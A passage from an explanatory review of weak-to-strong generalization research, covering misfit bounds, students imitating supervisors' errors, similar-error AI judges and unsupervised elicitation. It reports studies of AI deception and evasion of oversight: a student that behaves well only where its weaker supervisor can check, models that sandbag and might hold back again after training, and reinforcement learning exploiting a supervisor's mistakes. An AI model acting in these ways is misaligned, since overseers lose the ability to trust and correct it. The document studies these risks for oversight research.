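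*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that, in simple theoretical models, a student can also outperform its teacher by correcting the teacher's overfitting. In another of the paper's models, the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and the hard ones from its own broader training.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a lower bound on the student's improvement. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and call the student's average squared difference from the supervisor's labels the *misfit*. Under certain conditions,

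student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

So the student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

Suppose two houses are each worth £100,000, and the supervisor values them at £120,000 and £160,000. The student detects no relevant difference between the houses, so it has to give them the same value. Its closest fit to the supervisor's labels is £140,000 for each.

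- Supervisor's error: (2² + 6²)/2 = 20
- Student's error: (4² + 4²)/2 = 16
- Misfit: (2² + 2²)/2 = 4

The student's improvement of 4 equals the misfit. The student no longer makes the supervisor's mistaken distinction between the houses, but it still overvalues both.

The general proof is geometric. Each set of predictions the student could make is a point in a region that contains the truth but not the supervisor's labels. Training takes the student to the point in the region nearest the labels. If the angle at that point between the truth and the labels were less than 90°, the student could get closer to the labels by moving towards the truth, so it wouldn't be at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

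This argument needs four conditions:

- The task is to predict numbers, with squared error as the measure.
- The region is *convex*, meaning that the average of any two sets of predictions in it also lies in it. This holds if developers train only the model's last linear layer.
- The truth lies in the region.
- The student has enough labels to find the nearest point.

If the last two conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still holds with extra error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with different measures of error and disagreement. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on artificial data and molecular properties, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit.

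The conclusion can reverse if the truth lies outside the region. Suppose the houses really are worth 12 and 16, because one has a garden that the student can't take into account. The student still predicts 14 for both. The supervisor's error is now 0 and the student's is 4, so the same disagreement measures how much worse the student is. Charikar and colleagues observed this reversal when the "weak" model had the better internal representation of the data. They also saw it when they gave both models little data to learn from beforehand, because the simpler model then learned the better representation.

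The labels and the student's answers are identical in the two versions of the example, so nobody could tell from them whether training had helped. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this problem is general for students that learn linearly. In the simplest case,

improvement = the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent − the part of the truth that it can't represent,

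with both parts measured as average squares. This gives 4 − 0 for the first version and 0 − 4 for the second. Li and Cai also construct two possible worlds with exactly the same unlabelled data, in which training on a supervisor's labels helps in one and does harm in the other. Any method of telling which is the case, without true labels, will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. A limited number of true labels can settle the matter.

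### Has the student learned the task or the supervisor?

A student can fit its training labels by learning the task or by learning how the supervisor would label each example. If it learns the supervisor's mistakes, it has modeled its overseer instead of the task. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, plain training should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

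Burns and colleagues looked for imitation by counting how often the two models agreed. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the student on 75, divided like this:

| | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | 57 | 18 |
| **Student wrong** | 3 | 22 |

The student and supervisor agree on 57 + 22 = 79 questions. A perfect student would agree with this supervisor only on the 60 it answered correctly. When agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, most of the student's mistakes are also the supervisor's (here 22 out of 25). With plain training, agreement was often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

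When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on language tasks and 5 on chat preferences, but finding the peak requires true labels.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This encouraging result may not carry over to human supervisors. The students hadn't learned to imitate small language models, whereas training on human writing gives a model a lot of practice at predicting what people will say.

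Burns and colleagues tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every question and asking the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. An overseer whose mistakes are easy to predict may therefore benefit little from a student's greater ability.

We can infer from the same table that a supervisor that expected the student to give whatever answer the supervisor thought right would be mistaken on 21 of the 100 questions. A student that gets 15 more questions right than the supervisor must answer at least 15 differently. A perfect imitator would be completely predictable in this way, but no more useful than the supervisor. So a supervisor that wants a better student has to accept some answers it wouldn't have predicted from its own judgement.

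### When the overseer makes the same mistakes

The supervisor in the table would also approve all 22 of the mistakes it shares with the student. Shared mistakes could be more common if the overseer and the system are equally capable, especially if they are copies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no answers it is

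κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. (The full version also takes account of the models' probabilities and of which wrong answer each gives.)

Suppose one of these models oversees the other and rejects any answer that differs from its own. The table shows the percentage of all answers in each category.

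| Similarity of errors | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 (independent) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| κ = 0.5 | 4.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| κ = 1 (identical) | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The overseer is right 90% of the time in every row, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it is. If the overseer and the model make identical errors, they never disagree, so oversight looks perfect even though the overseer catches none of the model's errors.

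Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). After the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being judged, similarity and score still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

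Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, students also improved less from weak-to-strong training on tasks where their errors were more similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 46%.

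The students were also right 42.2% of the time on questions that the supervisor had answered correctly and the ceiling model hadn't. This suggests that the supervisor passed on some of its own knowledge, and that the "ceiling" isn't a true upper limit. By inference, two equally capable models could learn from each other if they knew different things, but a model would learn little from a copy of itself.

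In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. If that continues, replacing a copy with another company's model or taking a majority vote among AI judges may help less than one would hope. But the comparison used multiple-choice tests and models from early 2025 or before, and Goel and colleagues haven't shown that similarity causes either the judges' favouritism or the smaller training gains.

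Shared blind spots may partly explain why the Codex reviewer's comments led to revisions less often when Codex had written the code than when a person had. Differences between the two sets of changes could also explain this. Checking code is a different task from writing it, so even a copy might catch some of the mistakes it would make itself.

### Students with something to gain

The student in the original experiment has no goal that involves its supervisor's beliefs. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that the large model isn't already pretending to share its developers' aims.

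*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines a student model with conflicting objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless. The student could behave well on matters the supervisor understands and misbehave on others, gaining reward on one objective at the expense of the other. This deception increased with the gap in ability between the two models.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) tests whether weaker supervisors alone can restore the full performance of models trained to deliberately underperform, or *sandbag*, on mathematics, science and programming problems. Training on the weak supervisor's worked examples stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then recovered the rest of the lost performance. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes instead.

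This worked only if the model couldn't tell training from deployment. If it could, it might perform well during training and hold back again afterwards. Models that recognise tests may be able to do this. The Decoder also notes that the tasks were short and that the researchers had trained the models to sandbag, which may have made the habit easier to remove than one a model had developed by itself.

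### Working without the answers

Researchers need the correct answers to calculate a PGR, and they won't have them for tasks that nobody can judge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) removes the supervisor and trains a model on its own labels, chosen to be consistent with one another. On three tasks this worked as well as training on correct labels, though the researchers still needed the correct labels to make that comparison.

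Those tasks may have been unusually favourable. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that standard test sets tend to have similar numbers of true and false examples, only questions the model can definitely answer, and no feature that stands out more than truth does. They built datasets without these advantages, and no method they tried was reliable on them. Labels can also be consistent without being true, for instance if a model consistently reports what its supervisor believes, which is the same failure as imitation (an inference).

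### Forecasting the student

The supervisor in these experiments also never has to forecast what the student will do. It supplies labels, and the researchers measure the result. Some later work forecasts how well a student will learn. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the two models' internal representations, without any labels, to derive a measure that correlates strongly with the student's eventual performance. Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity also gives some indication, before training starts, of how well the student will learn.

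These forecasts are of average performance, so they don't identify the questions on which the student will depart from its supervisor. The student also never sees the forecasts. A closer test of the overseer's problem would have the supervisor forecast a trained student's answers to new questions, then repeat the experiment with a student that could work out the forecasts and benefited from proving them wrong. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.
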